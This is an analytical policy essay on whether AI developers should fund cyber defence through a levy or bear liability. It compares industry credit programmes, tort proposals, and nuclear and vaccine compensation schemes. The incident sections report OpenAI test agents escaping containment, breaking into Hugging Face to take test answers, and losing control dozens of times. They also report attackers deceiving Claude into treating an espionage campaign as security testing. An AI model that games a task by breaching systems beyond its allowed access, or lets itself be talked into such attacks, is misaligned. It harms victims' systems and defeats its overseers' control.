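OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, came out in late August with the support of Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations. It warned that AI-enabled attacks would become much more common within months, and blamed existing weaknesses on old bugs, poor settings and years of underfunding. It asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous flaws urgently, and asked security companies to help operators install AI tools and verify fixes.

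The letter asked governments to pay for cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act. It also asked them to share intelligence, co-ordinate the response to attacks, penalise attackers, and give hospitals, water utilities and local governments access to defensive AI and practical support. It asked frontier AI developers to provide defenders with funding, training and practical support, and to provide responsible access to their models. Developers were also asked to test systems with permission, report flaws privately, help to verify fixes, and share tools and threat assessments with governments and maintainers.

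Axios reported that the letter's signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and specified no investments, so a developer could sign it and give nothing. But OpenAI announced its $1 billion programme about a week later, which is some evidence that public appeals can work without a law. The companies also asked governments for money in the letter, which suggests that they do not regard their own help as enough.

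### What the credits are worth

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as credit for OpenAI's own products, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". Such credits cost the donor less than their face value because, as Brundage points out about his own plan, AI companies sell the use of their models at a profit. If serving $1 of use costs a developer 40 cents, it can give away $1 billion of credits for $400 million. The cost is lower still if some recipients leave credits unused, and a little higher if others would otherwise have paid full price.

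Credits can still be useful to an operator. OpenAI says that after the attacks on American water systems, teams used its help to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm that they worked, while the water supply continued. At the rural utility, a model might speed up the equipment inventory and suggest safer settings for the remote-access program. But the utility would still have to pay most of its $200,000 bill, because it needs cash for new controllers and staff.

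Free use can also tie an organisation to the supplier. Suppose a council-owned utility uses $20,000 of credits in six months and trains its staff on the product. Continuing at that rate would cost $40,000 a year at the normal price. OpenAI offers verified government bodies half price on Daybreak Blue, its service for common defensive work, which could cut the bill to $20,000. Another supplier might be cheaper, but the utility would have to retrain its staff and rebuild its routines to switch. A cash grant from a levy or a public budget would let it compare suppliers before it started.

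A more serious problem is that many pledges are short-lived. If OpenAI meets its target, defenders will use up the $1 billion by about March 2027, whereas Brundage wanted developers to provide $1 billion a year for five years. OpenAI may well renew the offer, but a utility cannot hire a permanent technician on the chance that it will. Companies could also cut back after a bad year, and each has some reason to let its rivals give instead.

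### Whether help reaches small operators

Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), when the project expanded in June, that power, water and healthcare had not been well represented in the first group. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and for most of them the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A utility serving 4,000 households would be a poor fit for a programme that chose its partners this way.

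Starting with large organisations has a reasonable defence. Many of the new partners maintain software that others rely on, so one repair can protect thousands of customers that never use the model. If the maker of the rural utility's pump controllers fixes a flaw, the utility receives the patch without needing AI expertise. Limiting access to a dangerous model also makes it less likely that an attacker will obtain it. But this approach does not help a utility whose controllers no longer receive patches, or whose main problem is a weak password.

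Later programmes focused more directly on organisations with little money. OpenAI gives priority to defenders with limited resources, and announced a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which gives thousands of American public bodies threat intelligence and help after attacks. The pilot offers access to Daybreak, training and practical help to an initial group that includes water systems. Anthropic says it has given models and technical support to more than half of US states since June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*).

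Anthropic's Cyber Mission works through 11 consultancies, security companies and equipment makers that operators already use, which could spare a small utility from learning a new system. But Constantin noted that Anthropic had not said who would pay for the computing or whether these partners would get free access to its models. If the partners bought AI at the normal price and charged their usual fees, a small utility might still not be able to afford the service. Anthropic itself said that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", which is close to Ji and Lohn's view.

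### What the programmes have delivered

Anthropic publishes a record of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which gives some idea of what Glasswing and related work have achieved. By 22 May 2026, it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects and knew of 97 that maintainers had patched, according to Openwall (2026), a site that hosts a security mailing list. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed the record again around the start of September, when Anthropic's models had produced 26,153 findings. About a tenth had reached maintainers, and the record listed 202 as fixed.

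Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, and is critical of the project. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes while its ledger listed 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, and the maintainers 51.3%. The ledger also listed 2,096 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but that had no confirmed fix, and 245 findings that it had withdrawn. These figures leave out repairs that Glasswing's corporate partners made to their own products.

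Patch the Planet appears to have turned a larger share of its findings into repairs than Glasswing did. By early November, Trail of Bits had examined 72 codebases and reported 2,055 issues, and maintainers had accepted 472 patches, or 23%. In Anthropic's ledger two months earlier, the equivalent share was about 8%, or roughly 17% if the dashboard's higher figure was correct. The comparison is rough, because the programmes covered different projects and may have counted different kinds of problem. Still, the engineers plausibly raised the share, because Trail of Bits removed false alarms before maintainers saw them and often supplied a patch, while many of Glasswing's findings were waiting for human review.

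In October, Anthropic also began offering open-source projects a free scanning service that sends its findings to maintainers without a human check. Projects have to opt in, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that some had asked for all the model's findings, including unreviewed ones. Maintainers of participating projects get reports sooner, along with a suggested patch, but have to check for themselves because some reports may be wrong.

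Anthropic said in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, although finding vulnerabilities was easier than ever. When the joint donation was announced in March, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, said that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams. He thought maintainers needed practical help with sorting and processing security reports. A levy or a public grant could pay for that help, but only a small number of engineers know the code, and either scheme would have to compete for them.

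## The case for liability instead of a levy

Some legal scholars would make AI developers pay for the harm their own systems cause. A developer would have to compensate a water utility, for example, if its model helped a criminal shut the utility down, but would owe nothing if its models had harmed nobody. These proposals offer an alternative to a cyber-defence levy, though the scholars were not writing about one.

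Suppose two developers each have revenue of $10 billion a year. One spends $100 million on blocking criminals, and its models still contribute $50 million of damage. The other spends nothing, and its models contribute $400 million. A levy of 1% of revenue would charge each of them $100 million, so the careful developer would spend $200 million in total and the careless one $100 million. If courts could instead make each pay for exactly the damage its models contributed, the careful developer would spend $150 million and the careless one $400 million.

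### Weil's case for strict liability

American courts mostly judge accidents under negligence law, which requires the victim to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this standard is too lenient on AI developers. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability if a criminal got round its safeguards and used the model for a huge scam. It might escape liability even if its engineers had expected the safeguards to fail.

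Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Strict liability applies to such activities, so developers would pay for foreseeable harm even if they had been careful. He thinks developers understand their systems better than regulators do, and would use that knowledge if harm to others affected their profits. If a new safeguard cost $50 million and prevented $200 million of expected damage, a strictly liable developer would expect to save $150 million by adding it.

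Weil expects this to slow innovation only when the expected harm from a system approaches its benefits. But a developer does not receive all the benefits. Suppose a model would earn its developer $100 million, save software makers $300 million by finding bugs, and help criminals do $200 million of damage. Releasing it would leave society $200 million better off, but a developer liable for all the damage would lose $100 million and might withhold the model.

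The proposal also depends on developers being able to prevent misuse. Weil contrasts AI with guns, because nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder. The contrast is weaker for cyberattacks, because Mozilla benefited from the same skill that helps criminals.

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) applies the same doctrine to hacking. Porcaro wrote it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He would let a victim recover the full loss from either the company hosting the model or the person using it. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for activities that threaten physical harm. A water utility's customers might have a claim if an attack contaminated their water, but a utility that lost only money and customer records would have a harder case.

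### Damages for near misses

Ordinary damages cannot deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it, because a bankrupt company pays no more for a larger disaster than for a smaller one. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a system causes modest harm that could easily have been much worse. He also favours compulsory insurance, with stricter requirements for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

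Charging companies for near misses works only if near misses are common. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and there are 1,000 near misses for each one. Courts could charge $1 billion per near miss and collect the full amount over time. If there were only ten near misses, courts would have to charge $100 billion for each, which few companies could pay. Courts would also need a way to estimate the danger of a catastrophe that did not happen.

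Weil accepts that liability does little to supply public goods. His example is safety research, which a developer may neglect because its rivals share the benefit, and he suggests funding it through prizes, subsidies and philanthropy. Repairs to free software are also public goods, so a developer that fears lawsuits has good reason to restrict its own model but less reason to pay for patches.

### Friedman's shared residual liability

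*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Each would contribute in proportion to its riskiness, which officials might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Friedman bases the proposal on US state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies cover the policyholders of an insurer that fails.

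Suppose developer A causes $100 billion of damage and can pay $40 billion, including its insurance. Developers B, C and D must pay the remaining $60 billion. Their riskiness scores add up to 100, so each point costs $600 million. The last column shows what would have happened if C had halved its score earlier.

| Developer | Riskiness score | Payment | Payment if C's score were 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
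| B | 50 | $30 billion | $35.3 billion |
| C | 30 | $18 billion | $10.6 billion |
| D | 20 | $12 billion | $14.1 billion |

By becoming safer, C would save about $7.4 billion in a catastrophe. If one had a 1% chance each year, the expected saving would be $74 million a year, which C could sensibly spend on safety. But its rivals would have to pay the $7.4 billion instead. They would also have a reason to watch A, share safety tools with it and press it to take fewer risks. A formula based on computing power and revenue might still fail to account for good safeguards, and then C could lower its score only by shrinking.

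One worry is moral hazard, since A might take more risks if its rivals would cover part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is to make A pay all it can before the others contribute anything. He notes that a company too poor to pay for a catastrophe already leaves part of the cost with the public. He also considers having the others contribute earlier to save a company close to an important safety breakthrough, perhaps by lending A the money.

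B, C and D would pay for damage they had not caused, so Friedman's rule resembles a levy that governments collect only after a disaster. The rule would not help a utility with a $200,000 loss, because a large developer could pay that by itself. Friedman also says the rule would have little effect if courts rarely held the original developer liable.

### Proof, cost and delay

Courts may rarely hold AI developers liable after ordinary cyberattacks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives one reason, which is that a victim may never learn whether the attacker used AI to find a flaw and write the exploit. Even if investigators found that the attacker had used AI, the victim would have to show which model it was and that the attack would have failed without it. The developer could also blame the software maker or the victim's slow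 patching.

Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, says courts do not always need to understand how an AI system works. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. This kind of inference helps when a developer's own agent breaks into a computer, as at Hugging Face, but much less when a human criminal uses a model for one step of an attack and the victim sees only the result.

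The difficulty of proving a case reduces developers' incentive to prevent attacks as well as victims' compensation. If the rural utility lost $200,000 and had a one-in-ten chance of proving its case, its claim would be worth $20,000 on average, probably less than its legal costs. A developer that expected to pay only $20,000 would not spend $50,000 to prevent the attack, even though doing so would save $150,000 overall. Courts could in theory multiply damages by ten when victims won, but they would need to know how many other victims had failed to sue.

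As with Frazier's AI Superfund, the money would also arrive only after the attack, too late to replace a vulnerable pump controller.

### What cyber insurance achieved

If developers faced more lawsuits, they would probably buy insurance, and insurers would help decide how much safety was worth paying for. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect this to work badly because of what happened in cybersecurity. California passed the first American law on notifying people of data breaches in 2002. As more people learned that companies had lost their data, more of them sued. The Ponemon Institute estimated in 2015 that a breached company spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach. Insurers began to sell cover for such costs.

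By 2012, American officials hoped that insurers would improve cybersecurity too. Insurers could use their claims records to learn which protections worked and charge less to customers that adopted them, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff find that cyber insurance helped companies cover the costs of attacks and limit their legal exposure but did little to strengthen their security.

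Insurers lacked good data because victims concealed many attacks and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 caught the industry unprepared. Most insurers also relied on questionnaires, which could show that a company used two-step logins but not that it had forgotten to turn them on for some old accounts. They usually set premiums by revenue and sector, so a company that improved its security often paid no less for its insurance.

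Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same problems, and prefer rules that require companies to test their systems and report harm. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Newer specialist companies are trying to measure the risk. An employee of one, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, describes several start-ups that help insurers price AI risk or sell cover for it.

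Experience with cyber insurance weakens one of the main arguments for liability over a levy. If a developer with $10 billion of revenue pays a $100 million premium regardless of how safe its models are, the premium affects its behaviour much as a 1% levy would.

A developer that paid its own damages would have a stronger incentive to prevent harm. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money because they cannot buy enough insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, doubt that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs, and conclude that lawmakers should combine it with liability. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* warns that strict liability could make compensating victims through insurance much more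 expensive.

### Where the law stands

As of early December 2026, no court or legislature appears to have settled whether a developer must pay when someone else uses its model for a cyberattack. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that, under current law, American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while standards of reasonable care are still developing. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

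Legislatures have mostly avoided deciding whether AI developers should be liable for harm. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have made some developers liable. The state's 2025 law, SB 53, focuses on transparency and limits penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that causes more than $1 billion of damage, as Schwarcz and Wolff note. In September 2026, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

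A European Union directive that takes effect in December 2026 will make it easier for people to claim compensation for defective commercial software, including AI. But only individuals have a right to compensation under the directive, so a water utility that lost its billing system would have to use other law.

The most important American case concerns a developer's own conduct. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that in September a non-profit law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. California's attorney general also sued on 16 November. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a condition that endangers the community. It alleges that OpenAI tested, without adequate safeguards, models it knew to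 be dangerous, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on the attack. California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the conduct.

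The state also argues in its complaint, much as one might argue for a levy, that governments, businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A victory for the state would not establish that developers must pay for crimes committed with their released models, because the case concerns agents that OpenAI was running itself.

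A nuisance lawsuit can sometimes pay for prevention. In 2000, Santa Clara County in California sued companies for making or selling lead paint, and other cities and counties later joined. A court ordered three of the companies to pay into a fund for making older homes safer, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. A similar order might fund other organisations' cyber defences, but the case might also take 19 years, and a hospital could not plan its budget around that.

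### Whether a levy would change liability

Supporters of liability may worry that a levy would interfere with liability. Paying a levy would not normally imply fault, since every company covered by the levy would owe it, including those whose models had never helped an attacker. However, if the law's preamble declared that frontier models cause cyberattacks, a victim might quote it as evidence. The legislature could prevent this by stating that neither the law's findings nor any payment is evidence of fault.

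A levy could weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm if it replaced lawsuits, because once the developer had paid its 1%, further damage would cost it nothing. If victims could still sue, the existing incentive would remain. The effect therefore depends largely on whether the industry obtained protection from lawsuits in return for paying, as American vaccine makers and nuclear operators did.

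### The vaccine injury programme

In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of a whooping-cough vaccine, several companies stopped making it, and shortages followed. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which combines a tax on vaccines with limits on lawsuits. Since 1997, the tax has been 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against, so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed at $2.25. The money goes into a trust fund that compensates people injured by vaccines.

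Someone who seeks compensation for an injury from a covered vaccine generally has to claim against the government before suing the manufacturer. Claimants do not have to prove fault. If the injury is on an official list and began within a set time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. Payments for pain and suffering cannot exceed $250,000. Claimants who reject the result can sue, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot argue that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

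By 2025, the programme had paid about $5 billion to roughly 12,000 of more than 28,000 claimants, and the trust fund held over $4 billion. Vaccine makers stayed in the market. But the Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years to resolve.

The programme shows that companies can fund compensation without admitting fault. About 60% of its awards have come from settlements in which the government did not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury. Its levy also replaces part of the companies' liability. The tax does not fall if a company makes a safer vaccine, so the scheme relies heavily on regulators, who must approve each vaccine before it is sold. American law requires no comparable approval before a developer releases an AI model.

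If a cyber-defence levy copied this bargain by limiting developers' liability, victims would be worse off than those in the vaccine programme. The vaccine fund compensates people who lose some of their right to sue. A cyber-defence fund would buy equipment and training, so a hospital that was attacked anyway might receive no compensation and be unable to sue the developer.

### The Price-Anderson nuclear system

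Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations without a limit on their liability. The operator of a large reactor site must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, with an annual limit of about $25 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, these contributions could total about $15 billion. The industry is not liable beyond these amounts, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

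Suppose an accident caused $5 billion of damage. Insurance would cover the first $500 million, and reactor operators would pay the remaining $4.5 billion over two years, about $47 million per reactor in total. As under Friedman's rule, companies that had not caused the accident would help to pay for it, but unlike under his rule, they would pay the same for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one.

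The pool has never had to pay. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, well within the insurance then available. Even with that money available, claimants still had to prove that the accident had harmed them. In 1996 a federal judge rejected test cases from people who blamed the accident for their cancers, because they had too little evidence of exposure to radiation.

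Japan's experience suggests that the American limit could be too low. Compensation after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 has exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times the American pool. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) observe in *Catastrophic Liability* that capping liability does not cap the harm, but they think caps could encourage AI developers to accept strict safety standards. Weil rejects a cap for frontier AI. He argues that regulators need the full threat of liability because they know how to make a reactor safe but not advanced AI.

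Price-Anderson is a poor model for funding cyber defence because the pool collects nothing until an accident happens. An AI pool would also be much smaller, because there are few frontier developers. Five companies paying $158 million each would supply $790 million, and each would have to promise $3 billion to match the nuclear pool.

### Keeping a levy and lawsuits separate

A legislature could adopt a levy without repeating either bargain. The law could say that:

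- payment is not evidence of fault or of causing any attack;
- payment does not prevent, limit or delay any lawsuit or penalty;
- an organisation that accepts a grant keeps its right to sue;
- nobody can recover the same cost twice.

Under the last rule, if the fund had paid $200,000 for the rural utility's new controllers, the utility could not also claim that sum from a developer. It could still claim for lost revenue after an attack. The law could let the fund recover its $200,000 if a court found a developer responsible for the need to replace the controllers.

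Developers would probably ask to reduce their levy by any damages they paid. The table shows how much a developer that owes a $50 million levy would pay in total under three possible rules.

| Damages paid to victims | No credit | Half of damages credited | All damages credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $30 million | $80 million | $65 million | $50 million |
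| $60 million | $110 million | $80 million | $60 million |

With full credit, the developer would pay nothing extra for the first $50 million of damages, so it would have little financial reason to prevent that harm. The fund would also lose money when attacks were most damaging. If the developer paid $30 million to victims, the fund would receive only $20 million from it. Half credit would preserve half the incentive, but the fund would still lose $15 million in this example.

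Subtracting the levy from damages instead would be worse for victims. A developer that had paid its $50 million levy would owe nothing more on a $30 million judgment. The victims would go without compensation unless the fund paid them, which would leave less money for defences.

Developers would have a stronger case for deducting damages from the levy if the levy were meant to match the harm they caused. Suppose a developer's models cause $50 million of harm a year and courts make it pay $5 million of that. A $50 million levy would bring its bill to $55 million, so it would pay for $5 million of the harm twice. The government could avoid this by setting the levy at $45 million, an estimate of the harm that court-ordered damages usually don't cover. If the levy were fixed in advance rather than reduced after each judgment, the developer would still save a dollar for every dollar of damages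 it avoided.

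## How far AI developers cause the cost of attacks

A single attack on a hospital can depend on a criminal, a flaw in the software, a missing patch and an AI model that made the attack cheaper. Removing any one of these might have prevented the whole loss, so there is no simple way to divide the blame among them. The table compares four cases, starting with the one in which the AI developer is most directly involved.

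| Case | AI developer | Software maker | Operator | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own agents attack someone | Ran the agents with some safeguards off | Left a flaw that let them reach the internet | Had weaknesses in its own systems | Nobody apart from the agents |
| Someone misuses a hosted model | Supplied a model that did most of the work, then detected the misuse | Left flaws in the targets' software | Ran the vulnerable systems | Chose the targets and deceived the model |
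| Someone alters an open-weight model | Published a model that it cannot monitor or recall | Left flaws in the target's software | Ran the vulnerable systems | Removed the safeguards and attacked |
| Research reveals an old weakness | Found the weakness and reported it | Followed standards that experts accepted | Depends on equipment that is hard to upgrade | Nobody, as far as the companies have disclosed |

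### A developer's own agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software. It had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI (2026) says it kept the agents in an isolated network, but they found a previously unknown flaw in another company's program and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in, and took solutions from its main database. About 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

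Hugging Face's own weaknesses contributed. The agents got in through its system for processing datasets, obtained several credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes any day of the week, which suggests that it could have responded faster.

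OpenAI's part was much larger, since it set the task, removed the safeguards and ran the agents. Better containment would have prevented the attack whatever the state of Hugging Face's defences. Damages or a fine would suit this case better than a levy, because investigators know which company was responsible and a levy would also charge its rivals. But other developers may have the same problem. The Record reported in September that Google's Gemini had breached three companies during a security test.

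### Misuse of a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A small number succeeded. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group chose the targets, built a system to run the campaign, and tricked Anthropic's Claude into treating the work as legitimate security testing.

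Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. This measures labour, some of which a state group might have done itself without AI. If its own hackers could have attacked ten of the 30 targets, Claude would account for the other 20 attempts. For a gang with no skilled hackers, Claude might account for all 30. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details, so some of its work was useless.

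After noticing the attack campaign in mid-September 2025, Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and warning affected organisations. Surnow observes that the company has escaped repercussions for the campaign. Anthropic controls access to its models and could have stopped the attackers sooner, which is a reason to hold it partly responsible. The same control allowed it to limit the damage.

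### An altered open-weight model

The publisher of an open-weight model cannot stop misuse by closing an attacker's account, because the attacker can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. The model's ability may also have come from a different company. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told the US Congress that a company can train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger one, against the stronger model's terms of use. The student gains much of the ability without the safeguards. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, which six large AI companies support.

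A gang might use such a model to attack a clinic through a flaw that the clinic and its software supplier had left open. The first developer created the ability but forbade copying, and the second company copied it anyway and published it. A levy on American developers might charge only the first company, although the second had the last chance to keep the model from the gang.

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. An American developer that held back a dangerous skill might gain about seven months before Chinese models had it, or longer if the Chinese companies had relied on copying its models' answers.

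Investigators may also struggle to tell which kind of model an attacker used. When Hugging Face first disclosed its break-in, it did not know whether the agents ran on a hosted model or an open-weight one. OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later, but a criminal gang would have no reason to reveal which model it had used.

### An old weakness that research reveals

The encryption weaknesses behind the December 2026 warning already existed, so finding them added to costs mainly by making organisations upgrade sooner. Whether this did harm or good depends on who else would have found the weaknesses, and when. A hospital that needs three years to upgrade has just enough time if a hostile state would have found them in 2029, but it hurries for little benefit if nobody else would have found them before 2035. Nobody can observe which would have happened, but progress in AI makes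 the first more likely, because other developers' models may soon be able to find the same weaknesses. The AI industry can therefore add to the cost even when the company that reports a weakness behaves well.

### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

The number of software flaws recorded each year has more than doubled, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, and another count reached 97,664 the next day, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people using AI to find flaws, but the company credited Anthropic with only 442, about 0.5% of the total.

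Some of the growth reflects changes in record-keeping. The website Zero Day Clock notes that more organisations can now issue the identifiers used in these counts, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions changes in reporting. The total is a poor measure of attacks because it counts reported flaws, which people often report so that the maker can fix them.

VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the first half of 2026 with the previous six months. Newly recorded flaws rose by 45% and newly exploited ones by 10%, to 495, so the exploited share fell by about a quarter. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in the two previous years. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, and Garrity warns that evidence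 of an attack often appears months or years later.

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to discover. This suggests that attackers are no more likely to exploit flaws found with AI than other flaws. The figure does not measure how often attackers use AI, because an attacker could use a model to exploit a flaw that a person found years ago.

Google's researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. At that pace the total for 2026 would be about 212, an increase of two-thirds. The researchers said attackers might be using AI to study patches and disclosures. In one case an AI agent found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, and six groups of attackers were exploiting it within a week of its disclosure. However, the attackers may have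 learned of the flaw from the public notice, and they might have exploited it without using AI.

### Intrusions and AI's share of them

The security company CrowdStrike recorded about 4% more intrusions in its August 2026 report, after a 27% rise in the 2025 edition, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026). The smaller rise is weak evidence that attacks have levelled off, because the two figures are not comparable. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) explains that earlier editions counted only intrusions in which a person was typing commands, while the new one, which covers the year to June, also counts automated attacks.

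CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) gives clearer evidence that attackers move quickly. For flaws with published code demonstrating them, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw came within 48 hours of the code's release. CrowdStrike says attackers were already getting faster before frontier AI, though it expects AI to speed them up further. It also found that break-ins using deceptive phone calls had doubled in six months. A patch would not stop these, because the callers trick staff into giving them access.

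In an earlier report, CrowdStrike (2026) found that attackers who use AI had increased their operations by 89% in a year. AI's share of all attacks could still be small, because this figure measures only growth. If such attackers had carried out 100 of 10,000 attacks one year and 189 of 10,000 the next, their share would have risen from 1% to just under 2%.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines ability rather than attacks. It combined about 15 tests and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of trend (plausible range three to 13 months), mainly at turning known flaws into working exploits. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also brought a surge in spending on finding them. Mythos found one minor flaw in cURL,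 whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, and raised four false alarms.

If other developers would have reached the same ability seven months after Anthropic, then Anthropic brought any resulting harm forward by seven months but did not cause all the harm that followed. Meserole argues that recent models are in line with long-term trends, but his main comparison uses a test of general programming rather than hacking. AI developers also support his organisation.

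None of these figures gives AI's share of attacks or losses. Researchers trying to estimate it would face the same problem of proof as a victim in court, but across a large sample of attacks. There is some direct evidence of attackers using AI to build exploits. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reports that the company found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that it believes AI helped to develop the exploit. Google may have stopped the attacker before a planned large-scale attack. A government could reasonably conclude that AI adds to the cost of attacks, but it would have to guess the amount to set a levy that matched it.

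### Are software makers the real source?

A critic of the levy can argue that AI models can only exploit flaws that already exist. Software makers wrote the code, profited from it and decided how much to spend on checking it. Surnow argues that they could release products first and repair them later because people rarely found unknown flaws and attackers took a long time to use them. She says the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first working attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Such estimates depend heavily on what researchers count, and Garrity's median is 80 days, but both figures support Surnow's view that makers should find more flaws before release.

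Some software makers could clearly have done better. Uren (2026) reports in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* that an official American review board blamed Microsoft for a "cascade of security failures", and that Microsoft's chief executive soon afterwards told staff that security was the top priority. On the view that software makers are responsible, governments should charge companies that sell insecure software, whether or not they develop AI. Microsoft and Google sell software and develop AI, so they might pay under either this charge or a levy on AI developers. It would be harder to justify charging the volunteers who maintain free software, since they gain little from its use.

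The best reply is that a hidden flaw does less harm while it is expensive to find. Suppose four clinics use the same flawed program and a gang can extort $10,000 from each. If finding and exploiting the flaw takes $50,000 of an expert's time, the gang would lose $10,000 by attacking all four. If a model cuts that cost to $2,000, the gang makes $38,000. The clinics are now in danger even though the software maker has not changed the code. Meserole expects this change to affect small water, health and local government bodies, which skilled attackers may previously have thought were not worth the effort.

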